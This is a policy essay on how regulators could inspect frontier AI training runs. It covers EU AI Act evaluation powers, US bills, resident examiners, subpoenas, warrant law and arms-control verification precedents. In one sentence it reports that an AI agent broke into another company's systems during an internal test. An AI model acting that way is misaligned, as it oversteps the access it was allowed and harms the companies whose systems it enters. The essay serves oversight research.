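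Evaluators who use a customer's interface see the model with its safety filters in place, so they can't easily tell whether it lacks an ability or the filters are blocking it. With the weights, they can fine-tune a copy and see whether a little extra training brings out an ability the model did not show before. The Commission may also require the provider to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, because the provider could otherwise read the test questions and adjust the model before the evaluators finished. The decision requesting access can also set a minimum connection speed, which matters if a test involves thousands of long tasks.

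Access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. Officials checking whether a provider has published an adequate summary of its training content would struggle to justify demanding the weights. Providers have fewer obligations for models that are below 10^25 FLOP and have not been designated, so the access that officials can justify will often be narrower.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. To judge their independence, it considers any ownership, staff or resources they share with AI providers, and any contracts with them over at least the previous 12 months. These criteria could count against some of the most experienced evaluators, who now work inside American companies under agreements with those companies. A provider may give reasons for objecting to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

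A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. If the Commission finds an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market.

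These powers have two large gaps for someone who wants to inspect a training run. First, they concern the model, which may be hosted in a different country from the chips that trained it. Officials would have to request training logs as documents under Article 91. Second, Article 92 gives officials no right to enter a building. EU competition officials can enter a company's offices and search its records, but an AI Office official who suspects that a company has an undeclared cluster of chips has to request information in writing.

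### Models that are not on the market

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. A training run is development in the ordinary sense of the word, so Article 92, read literally, does not let officials evaluate a model until it launches in the EU.

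Other parts of the law are hard to reconcile with that reading. The duty to notify can arise well before launch, and the Commission counts pre-training as part of a model's life cycle. The July regulation allows officials to prevent a model from being made available, which suggests they can act before a launch. But this provision could also refer to a model already on sale that the Commission wants to withhold from new customers. It also requires an apparent infringement, so the company must already have owed some duty that it failed to perform.

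The notification duty clearly applies to a training run in progress. The evaluation power probably does not, although the text is open to argument. The "structured dialogue" falls between the two. The AI Office may start one before it requests access, and can use it to ask about internal testing and safeguards. Article 92 does not oblige a company to answer, but a company that already sells other models in Europe has good reason to maintain good relations with the Office.

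Models that a company uses only internally are an even harder case. Recital 97 of the Act treats a model as on the market if the developer builds it into its own commercial product, but makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A company could train a model, use it for a year to design its successor and never sell it. Lawyers could dispute whether that work was "essential" to the later product, and in the meantime the AI Office would have no clear right to examine the model, even if it were the most capable in the world.

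### Three bills in Congress

According to the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, the three main American bills would all put a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in who examines the developer's work and when.

As introduced in July, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers. It counts revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies.

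| Tier | Test | Who examines the developer's work |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP | No outside examiner |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | A private auditor, once a year |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion | A verification organisation licensed by the government, continuously, with a report at least every six months |

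The auditor checks whether the developer has kept to its own published safety framework. The verification organisation also judges whether the framework is good enough, including for models that the developer uses only internally. Both are entitled to access the records, systems and staff they reasonably need. The auditor may have to read sensitive material at the developer's premises, and the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. The developer may restrict the verification organisation's work only through reasonable, narrowly tailored protections for trade secrets and confidential business information. The verification organisation must describe any material limitation in its report, which goes to the government and the developer at the same time.

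Under this design, the compute threshold determines which companies an outsider may examine, but has less effect on which of their training runs the outsider may examine. Suppose one very large company has already trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and is now training another with 7 × 10^25. Its verifier could probably ask about the smaller run if that information were needed to judge how the company monitors risk. No verifier could ask anything of a second company that has the same budget but has never used more than 9 × 10^25 FLOP on a run.

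The words "started to train" seem to bring a company under the bill during its first large run. But the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the threshold and is available or in use in commerce, so a developer could argue that an unfinished model doesn't qualify. The government could answer that this reading would leave "started to train" with almost no effect. The bill's sponsors would do better to settle the question in the text.

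The July bill gives the government very little authority to inspect training runs itself. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill includes no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents. Yet the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The evidence for such a finding would have to come mainly from the companies' incident reports and from the verifiers, who must refer an imminent risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. Because the verifiers would cover only about five companies, the Secretary would have no dependable way of learning that a run at any other company needed to be stopped.

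The bill also lets the regulator raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so the regulator could not correct for more efficient training. *Congress moves at tech pace* recommends that the sponsors allow reductions instead.

Some of this may already be out of date. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action on the bill since the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced. Trahan has since published a summary of a revised version, but the full text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The main reported change is that the revision would let stronger state rules stand, whereas the July text would have stopped states from adding their own audit requirements, including the outside audits in Illinois' law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had called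 the bill's predecessor the best federal framework so far, but judged it harmful on balance because it displaced so much state law.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model, and would rely on independent organisations to do the checking. Licensing gives the regulator leverage, since a company that wants to sell its model has a strong reason to cooperate. But the requirement applies only to release, so a company that never intends to release a model presumably has no need to apply.

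The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would cover that case. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external deployment. It would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to keep within limits on the growth of capabilities or on the inputs to development. Compute is an obvious input, and a limit on it would mean little unless somebody could measure it during the run. So the draft may imply some inspection of training even though its testing duty is tied to deployment. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Apart from the emergency power, most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, much longer than a training run of three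 or four months.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run evaluation system could be faster and more independent than a private evaluation industry built from scratch. It also warns that a requirement for government assessment is only as strong as the agency's staffing. This is a concern for CAISI, which the government has renamed twice. The law firm WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how staff and leadership changes have affected the centre's capacity and independence (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026).

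California may reach further into training than any of the three bills. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that in November the governor released recommendations that would require independent safety testing through all stages of training, development and deployment. The recommendations still need legislation, but the state has already enacted a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors.

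### Rules for companies instead of runs

The upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act are partly entity-based. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the general case for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They proposed basing rules on features of the developer, such as its annual spending on AI research and development, partly because training compute had become a worse guide to a model's abilities.

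Their other main argument is that many of the risks come from the company as a whole. A developer can have poor security, use an unreleased model recklessly in its own research or ignore warnings from staff, and none of these problems is specific to one training run. Examining the company allows all its work to be considered together. A spending test also spares start-ups and university groups, which rarely spend a billion dollars.

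The approach also helps with inspections because accountants already audit a company's spending, so a regulator can establish that the company is covered without first learning what it trained. Splitting a run into parts or relabeling it as several experiments leaves the developer's spending on chips about the same.

It is difficult to choose which feature of the company to test. Revenue alone is a poor test, because a well-funded laboratory with no sales can still train frontier models. The FRONTIER Act has no revenue test in its lowest tier, but its higher tiers require both revenue and spending. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion of investors' money and sold nothing would not count as "large", so it would not need an auditor even if it were training the most dangerous model in the country.

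Other proposals have similar problems. The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The breach began during an internal test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill covers only systems offered to others and only incidents outside structured testing, so it might not have applied to this breach.

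Representative Pramila Jayapal would use an AI company's market value to determine who must approve its federal charter. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, while smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority. The $1 billion threshold would cover a laboratory without revenue if investors valued it highly enough. But the proposal does not define an "AI company", so it is unclear whether a bank that trains its own models would need a charter.

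Even a well-defined spending test would miss a small team that learned to do cheaply what once required billions, and compute and chip thresholds might miss it too. The entity test is a good way to decide which companies should have permanent examiners, but the authority would still need another power to inspect a newcomer that raised suspicion.

### Resident examiners

Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners have had permanent access to private companies for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and it does not need an accident or suspicion to do so. Federal regulations require the operator to give the inspectors office space and, once they have passed the usual identity, security and radiation checks, the same immediate, unfettered access as regular plant employees. The operator's staff may not warn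 colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

Federal examiners also work full-time at the largest American banks. By law, an examiner of a national bank may look into all its affairs and question its officers under oath. Larger banks are supervised more intensively, but every national bank must admit examiners, even if it has not reported making an especially large or risky loan.

Several proposals would copy these arrangements for AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing examiners inside AI companies, as regulators do at banks and nuclear plants. It also cites the Pentagon, which stations staff in its contractors' factories to watch weapons being built. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators with "employee-like access" and for mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models (Common Dreams' *As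 Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

Anthropic had already begun a voluntary version, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have employee-like access and comparing them to resident bank examiners. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) followed a month later with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the terms.

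| Examiner | Legal basis | May see | Publication | What the company may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC resident inspectors | Federal regulation and the plant's licence | What regular plant employees can reach | The NRC publishes most inspection reports, except on security | Almost nothing |
| Bank examiners | Federal statute | All the bank's affairs | Examination reports are confidential | Almost nothing |
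| METR at Anthropic | Agreement with the company | Roughly what employees can see | METR reports, and Anthropic has no veto | Narrow redactions from reports |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Agreements with the company | What falls within an agreed scope | The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for delays | Matters outside the scope; confidential information in reports |

On publication, METR's position at Anthropic is closer to a nuclear inspector's than to a bank examiner's. A bank examiner can see more, partly because the results stay secret. Companies often show inspectors more when they trust them not to publish it. Anthropic has accepted both wide access and public reports, but unlike a nuclear operator, it can end the arrangement.

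"Employee-like" access is also less precise than it sounds, because most employees can't see everything at a company that keeps its most valuable methods within small teams. Six people with an ordinary engineer's permissions might learn about every large run from the internal schedule, or never hear of one that a separate team kept secret. The NRC's rule works partly because a reactor is hard to hide from people who work beside it. A useful agreement would name the systems that examiners can search, starting with the one that assigns jobs to chips.

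OpenAI's approach has a different weakness. A suspicious run elsewhere in the company may fall outside the scope of an assessor assigned to, for example, the monitoring of a model's reasoning. Using four organisations with different skills should help, although one of them would still need to be examining the part of the company where the run takes place.

The White House's September accord promises less. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary, with internal and external auditors assessing safety. The administration has given developers until 31 December to hire external auditors. But the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until the end of January, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), so the auditors may start work before the government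 has set those standards. An auditor hired under a voluntary accord has no legal claim to records the company withholds, and what the auditor may publish presumably depends on the contract.

Access also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on what examiners find. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory findings still open, according to the Federal Reserve's review that year. Supervisors had identified weaknesses in how the bank managed risk, but were too slow to make it fix them. METR has no enforcement powers, so its influence depends on publishing something that embarrasses a company or alerts a government that can intervene.

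### Subpoenas

American agencies can also investigate AI companies under laws that do not mention training compute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

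An agency needs little justification to use this power. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court compared an agency such as the FTC to a grand jury, which can investigate a possible violation "just because it wants assurance" that none has happened. The agency's demand must fall within its authority, be reasonably specific and seek relevant information. These conditions don't depend on compute, so they apply equally to training runs of 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP.

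The main limit is the FTC's authority, which covers unfair or deceptive practices. If a company tells customers that it tests every model before using it, the agency can ask for the test records and a list of the runs they should cover. If the company trains a model in secret and makes no claims about it, an investigator would have more trouble explaining the consumer protection issue. The FTC usually asks for documents and testimony, which arrive weeks later, after the company's lawyers have reviewed them. If a company refuses, the agency has to ask a court to enforce the demand. This process works well for reconstructing a past run, as long as the records survive, but poorly for checking one that is under way.

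Congress can also issue subpoenas. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and WilmerHale expects them to use hearings and document requests to examine how developers test their models before release. Such inquiries cannot replace regular inspections because they depend on which party controls a committee and on its members' current priorities.

### Inspections without a warrant

An American law that sent federal inspectors into data centres would also have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In 1975, a federal safety inspector tried to inspect a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho. The owner learned that nobody had complained and that the business had come up in the agency's selection process, and refused to let the inspector in. In the leading case, *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that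 the inspector needed a warrant.

The ruling restricted inspections less than it seems to. The Court said that the agency could get a warrant without evidence of a violation at that particular business if it showed that it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. The agency could also get the warrant without telling the owner, so the inspection could still be a surprise.

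A lottery of large data centres fits this reasoning well. Congress could, for example, require owners to register every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents and have an agency draw five each quarter. The agency could explain the draw to a judge, obtain a warrant for the training logs and arrive unannounced, without having to show that anyone had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. The judge's review is meant to prevent officials from choosing a site because its owner has criticised the government.

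Inspectors can sometimes search businesses in a "closely regulated" industry without a warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard under a state law aimed at car theft. It set three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the scheme, and the law must protect owners comparably to a warrant by limiting who can inspect, when and for what.

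AI developers could object that their industry has little history of regulation. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, partly because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare. A government lawyer would cite that reasoning, since several developers say publicly that their technology could be catastrophic. Still, the Court treated these industries as a narrow exception, and an agency that relied on it for AI would take a considerable legal risk when it could seek a warrant instead.

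*Patel* applies more directly to records. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and a hotelkeeper who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the requirement because hotelkeepers could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment. The city could still use subpoenas that a hotelkeeper could challenge, and the police could guard a register in the meantime if they feared tampering. A law on training logs could work the same way. The agency would demand the logs, the developer would have to preserve them unchanged, and a judge would quickly hear any objection.

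The FRONTIER Act's use of private auditors may not avoid these questions. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug and alcohol tests that private railways carried out under federal rules, and a developer could argue that a verifier it must hire by law is in a similar position. The Act's fines strengthen this argument. A very large developer that denies its verifier access faces up to $1 million a day for each violation. The government would have to go to court to collect, but the fines could keep growing while the judge considered the case. At the maximum rate, a single violation would reach $90 million after 90 days. A company with a reasonable objection might give in because it could not afford to wait for a ruling. Congress could address this problem by suspending the fines during a prompt court review and requiring the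 developer to preserve the disputed records until the court decides.

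## How training runs differ from troops, tanks and missiles as objects of inspection

Inspectors with a warrant or a treaty right to enter still need something to check. Arms inspectors have usually had a physical object to examine, such as tanks to count or a missile to measure. A training run is a process, and inspectors may arrive after it has finished. How much this matters depends on what the rule requires them to establish and what else they would learn while establishing it.

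### Telling two missiles apart

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three nuclear warheads, but not the SS-25, which carried one and had a much longer range. The SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister on a mobile launcher, and American negotiators worried that the canister could hide an SS-20.

Warheads emit neutrons, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a history of the inspections, describes how the two governments turned this into a test. In the summer of 1989, an American team took benchmark readings at two Soviet bases, one for each type of missile, and its Soviet escorts confirmed them. At later inspections, the team measured the outside of each canister. A reading within 50% of the benchmark cleared the missile. If the difference was larger, the Soviet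 side had to open the canister. Whatever the readings showed, the team could also choose one canister at random and look inside. If one of nine canisters held an SS-20, the random choice alone had an 11% chance of finding it, so detection depended mainly on the neutron readings.

Inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads themselves, so they did not have to trust Soviet paperwork. Both sides recorded and processed the readings, which left less to dispute afterwards. Measuring from outside the canister also revealed little about the missile beyond what the inspectors needed to know.

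The method also lasted. Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, designed the detectors in the late 1980s, and inspectors later used them under two other nuclear treaties to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were. Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* reports that the laboratory replaced them only when its staff had to call retired suppliers for spare parts.

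Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check against objective standards. No comparable measurement can detect an AI model's harmful behaviour before it happens. Researchers are studying what goes on inside models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

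This is a bigger problem for a rule about dangerous capabilities than for a rule about compute, because inspectors can estimate a run's compute from the hardware without knowing what the model can do. A power meter can help, since busy chips draw more electricity, but its readings alone cannot reliably show whether the chips were training one model, training ten or answering customers' questions.

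### What inspectors would find in a data centre

The invented run of 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP occupied 20,000 H100s for about 104 days. Inspectors who arrive on day 50 can count the chips and calculate the most computing the site could have done so far. If they arrive on day 110, the same chips may be serving customers, and their appearance won't show what they were used for a week earlier.

Once a training run has ended, the evidence is mostly in the operator's own records, which the operator could alter. These include logs, power readings and checkpoints, which are copies of a model that developers save during training in case something crashes. Military exercises also sometimes end before inspectors arrive, but thousands of soldiers took part and people along the railway saw the tanks, whereas only a small team may know what a training run was for.

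A tank has a recognisable shape and can't do much except fight. The same H100s can train a model, serve customers and simulate the weather in a single day, and the operator only has to start different software. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, describe a similar problem with AI-enabled weapons. A "smart" weapon may look just like a "dumb" one, and a government could change the software as soon as inspectors left, far faster than it could build another missile. Continuous monitoring would catch the change, but they warn that it could also make a routine update on the eve of a conflict look like a violation.

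The finished model is also easy to move. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes, which would fit on a portable drive. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send it abroad in about 11 minutes. The United States and the Soviet Union eliminated all their declared INF missiles by the end of May 1991, and a destroyed missile cannot be restored. But inspectors who watch a developer delete a banned model cannot tell whether another copy exists. Meta tried to limit access to its LLaMA model, but someone leaked it on the forum 4chan. Because using a model takes much less compute than training it, Lamberth and Scharre conclude that controls on compute work best at the training stage.

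The people responsible for a training run may be in a different country from the chips. A missile crew has to work near its launcher, but engineers can start and supervise a run over the internet, in a rented data centre they have never visited. Inspectors at the site would meet technicians who replace faulty parts and may know nothing about the model. To question the engineers or read their instructions, inspectors would need a right of access to the developer as well as to the data centre.

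### How inspections can expose too much

Inspectors could overcome many of these problems if they could see everything, but few governments would allow that. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments refuse because inspectors would also see things that could help an enemy. This would explain why rivals so rarely agree to limit arms, even though arms races are expensive and both sides should prefer an agreement that preserves the balance between them at a lower cost. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation, is not enough on its own, because a government could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

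In their model, one state can arm in secret and the other monitors it. Leaving out the discount for delay, the two can make a deal that the first state will not secretly break if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects the attempt. S is the joint benefit of the deal, which sets the largest reward the monitoring state can offer for compliance. G is what the first state gains by arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying. The bracket gives the chance that a cheating state loses the reward. It includes λ because, in the model, everybody notices a successful attempt.

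Suppose λ is 20%, S is 30, G is 100 and k is 2. The right side is 18, and the monitoring state must detect at least 50% of attempts. If the first state can arm faster, so that λ is 30%, the required detection rate rises to about 90%. Short training runs therefore require much better monitoring. The requirement is stricter still because a developer can hide a finished model. If a secret model were worth as much to its owner as a known one, the λ in the bracket would drop out, and the required detection rate in the original example would be 60%.

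This gives the minimum amount of monitoring a deal needs. There is also a maximum, beyond which the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own forces, using what it had learned. A deal that depends on inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

Between the world wars, governments agreed to limit large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of it. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which was a weakness but not a violation.

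Iraq had a reason to obstruct weapons inspectors before the 2003 war, even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The office responsible for concealing the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide. An AI developer that refuses to show inspectors its training code may likewise be protecting a valuable method, so inspectors should be careful about treating a refusal as proof of guilt.

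Negotiators can sometimes reduce how much an inspection reveals. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile facilities, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The INF negotiators later settled on access to a single production plant, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of permitted ones. Inspectors would miss some violations, but both governments could accept that risk.

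### Distinguishing a technology from its civilian uses

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two variables to explain why some technologies are harder to inspect than others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on a technology's physical features, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and they are more likely to see unrelated secrets when the technology is highly integrated.

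Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies. The table gives some of their examples.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to an agreement | Warships and tanks: governments rely on their own intelligence or accept restricted visits |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: governments need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them | Drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology: a "dead zone" in which almost every attempt at an agreement fails |

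A technology can move between these categories. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and the United States wanted extensive inspections to tell them apart. A decade later, the missiles were in silos and the space rockets were larger and launched from well-known sites, so American negotiators stopped asking for inspections. By contrast, as satellites became more versatile, the two governments could no longer agree on which spacecraft were weapons, and Soviet negotiators asked to include the civilian Space Shuttle in a ban.

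In their conclusion, Vaynman and Volpe forecast that AI will fall into the dead zone, because only a close look at a system's code might reveal its purpose and because so many military and commercial systems will use it. This forecast is not a result from their data. They excluded components such as microprocessors, which are not weapons on their own, so their cases do not directly test an agreement about chips. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is at least as pessimistic. It describes civilian and military AI as identical technologies in different settings, and any attempt to restrict only the military kind as structurally impossible.

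A rule about training runs can apply regardless of what the model is for. If it covers every run above 10^26 FLOP, inspectors need only tell large training runs from other computing. Lamberth and Scharre note that several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, which was easier to verify than limiting only the nuclear-armed ones.

AI training seems somewhat easier to distinguish on this narrower question. A large run needs thousands of chips working together for weeks, which rules out most buildings and computers. But a data centre that serves millions of customers can look much the same from outside, and its operator may be able to switch to training within hours. Integration remains high, since one site may hold hospital records, company secrets and military work. A rule based on compute therefore moves AI training out of the worst part of the dead zone and closer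 to warships, although converting a cargo ship into a battleship would take far longer than switching a data centre to training.

Governments could also try to make military AI easier to distinguish from commercial AI. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) draws on the INF Treaty and suggests that highly specialised military models would be easier to tell apart from commercial ones. This would help an agreement about military use if armed forces were willing to give up general-purpose models, but it would not help inspectors find out how much compute a run had used.

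A poor trade-off between assurance and exposure may not prevent every agreement. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts that arms control for AI in general is unlikely, but argues that control of superintelligence could succeed without an ideal trade-off. Coe and Vaynman's formula shows one way this could happen. A government that expects winning the race to harm it has a small or even negative G, so it has little temptation to cheat and needs less monitoring, whereas G is very large for a government that expects victory to bring permanent dominance.

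### An agreement to declare training runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, August 2026) works through these problems for a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Both countries would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of compute on the chips the agreement covered. Developers could proceed with these runs only if they declared them and allowed monitoring. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and other evidence, and would request managed access if it found signs of a violation.

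The secretariat in Daley's outline could ask to examine a run that its developer had placed below the threshold, because access depends on evidence of a violation rather than a declaration. But the outline sets no standard for that evidence, and the secretariat only "requests" access, so a host government might still refuse.

The agreement would give each country warning of the other's large runs but would not limit those runs. Daley thinks this could appeal to both governments if neither expects a small lead to last. If the leading country expects its advantage to become permanent, it has little reason to tell its rival what it is doing.

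To confirm that a declared run used less than an agreed amount of compute, the secretariat might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are, what data passes between them and what code they run. A rival with the same information would learn how quickly the country could assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

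Daley therefore proposes a requirement he calls filterability. Monitors should be able to obtain the answer about compliance separately from other information, and the inspected country should be able to check what they collected, kept and disclosed. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they see is not enough. The INF neutron test nearly met this standard, since a reading from outside a canister revealed little about the missile beyond its number of warheads.

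Separating the answer from the secrets is harder for computing because even a narrow answer can reveal something secret. Suppose a laboratory reports only its total compute each month. After a year, a rival could see when the laboratory runs its largest experiments. The rival could combine the totals with power data, satellite images and job advertisements, and might work out when the next model was due. It could also keep the data and analyse it again years later with better software. Daley concedes that nobody has shown that filterability is achievable against a hostile state. He cites recent research on limiting disclosure, but it measured and reduced leaks in only six narrow tasks.

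He also argues that better analysis helps both monitors and spies. Software that can find an undeclared run in power data may also reveal a laboratory's schedule or a country's spare capacity. This could make agreement harder, because the inspected country has a reason to provide less data, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand greater access.

This cycle is plausible but not inevitable. The sensor at the INF missile plant was also a technical improvement, but it made an agreement easier because it collected less information than a human inspector would have. Daley's warning applies most strongly to tools that extract more information from data the monitors already have. Negotiators could favour instruments that collect only what is needed to check compliance, although they could not stop intelligence agencies from improving their own analysis.

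Critics can also keep raising the standard of proof. During the nuclear test ban negotiations, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but opponents tended to make the assumptions most favourable to a country that cheated. Opponents of a compute agreement could make similar assumptions about hidden clusters or runs split between companies. Daley recommends that experts trusted by both sides test such methods before negotiating positions become fixed. Seismologists spent two decades on comparable work for the nuclear test ban, which would be far too slow for AI.

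### Inspectors' pay and the pace of change

An AI inspectorate would have to compete with AI companies for staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI developers. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years' service, so it regularly loses experienced people.

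Cost alone would not be a great obstacle if governments cared enough. Paying 100 inspectors $1 million a year each would cost $100 million annually, about a sixth of the price of 20,000 H100s in 2025. Governments might find it awkward to pay inspectors more than ministers. Many tasks don't require a leading researcher, since technicians can count chips and check seals. The inspectorate would need its most expensive staff to judge whether a developer's explanation of an unusual run made sense.

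Even if inspectors were well paid, their next jobs would be a problem, because someone who has spent three years reading developers' training code would be very valuable to a competitor. A long ban on joining a competitor would protect the developers, but it would also make inspection jobs less attractive.

Inspectors' knowledge would also go out of date quickly. The procedures that the Chemical Weapons Convention introduced in 1997 still largely work because the weapons have changed little. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of six to 24 months, so an inspector who stayed for seven years would see between three and 14 cycles. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) similarly warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design regulations. A treaty could adapt more easily if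 it fixed the inspectors' rights and left the technical methods to an annex that the inspectorate could revise without states having to ratify the changes.

### Why the differences may be manageable

Andersson Sundén and colleagues consider dual use a harder problem for AI than for chemical weapons. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, but the same cluster of chips can train medical models or help produce cyberweapons. AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability was dangerous, which takes more than detecting a substance.

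Chemical inspectors have a harder job than the example of sarin suggests. They also visit plants that make phosgene for plastics. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, because uranium enrichment plants can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. In both cases, inspectors mainly compare what a plant has done with what its government declared. AI inspectors could compare actual and declared compute use in the same way, without judging the finished model. Biology is a less encouraging precedent. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent inspection system, although Daley attributes this partly to disputes over trade secrets, biodefence and export controls.

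Large data centres are also easier to find than many weapons programmes. They need a lot of power and cooling, and their chips come from a few suppliers. In 2022 the United States was able to restrict sales to China of advanced chips made by foreign companies, because those companies depended on American equipment. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), some researchers see chips as the counterpart of the enriched uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors track. The comparison is useful for accounting, but uranium needs further processing before anyone can use it in a weapon, whereas a smuggled chip is ready to use. Still, a large run needs many chips, so Lamberth and Scharre think that controls could work even if some chips got past them.

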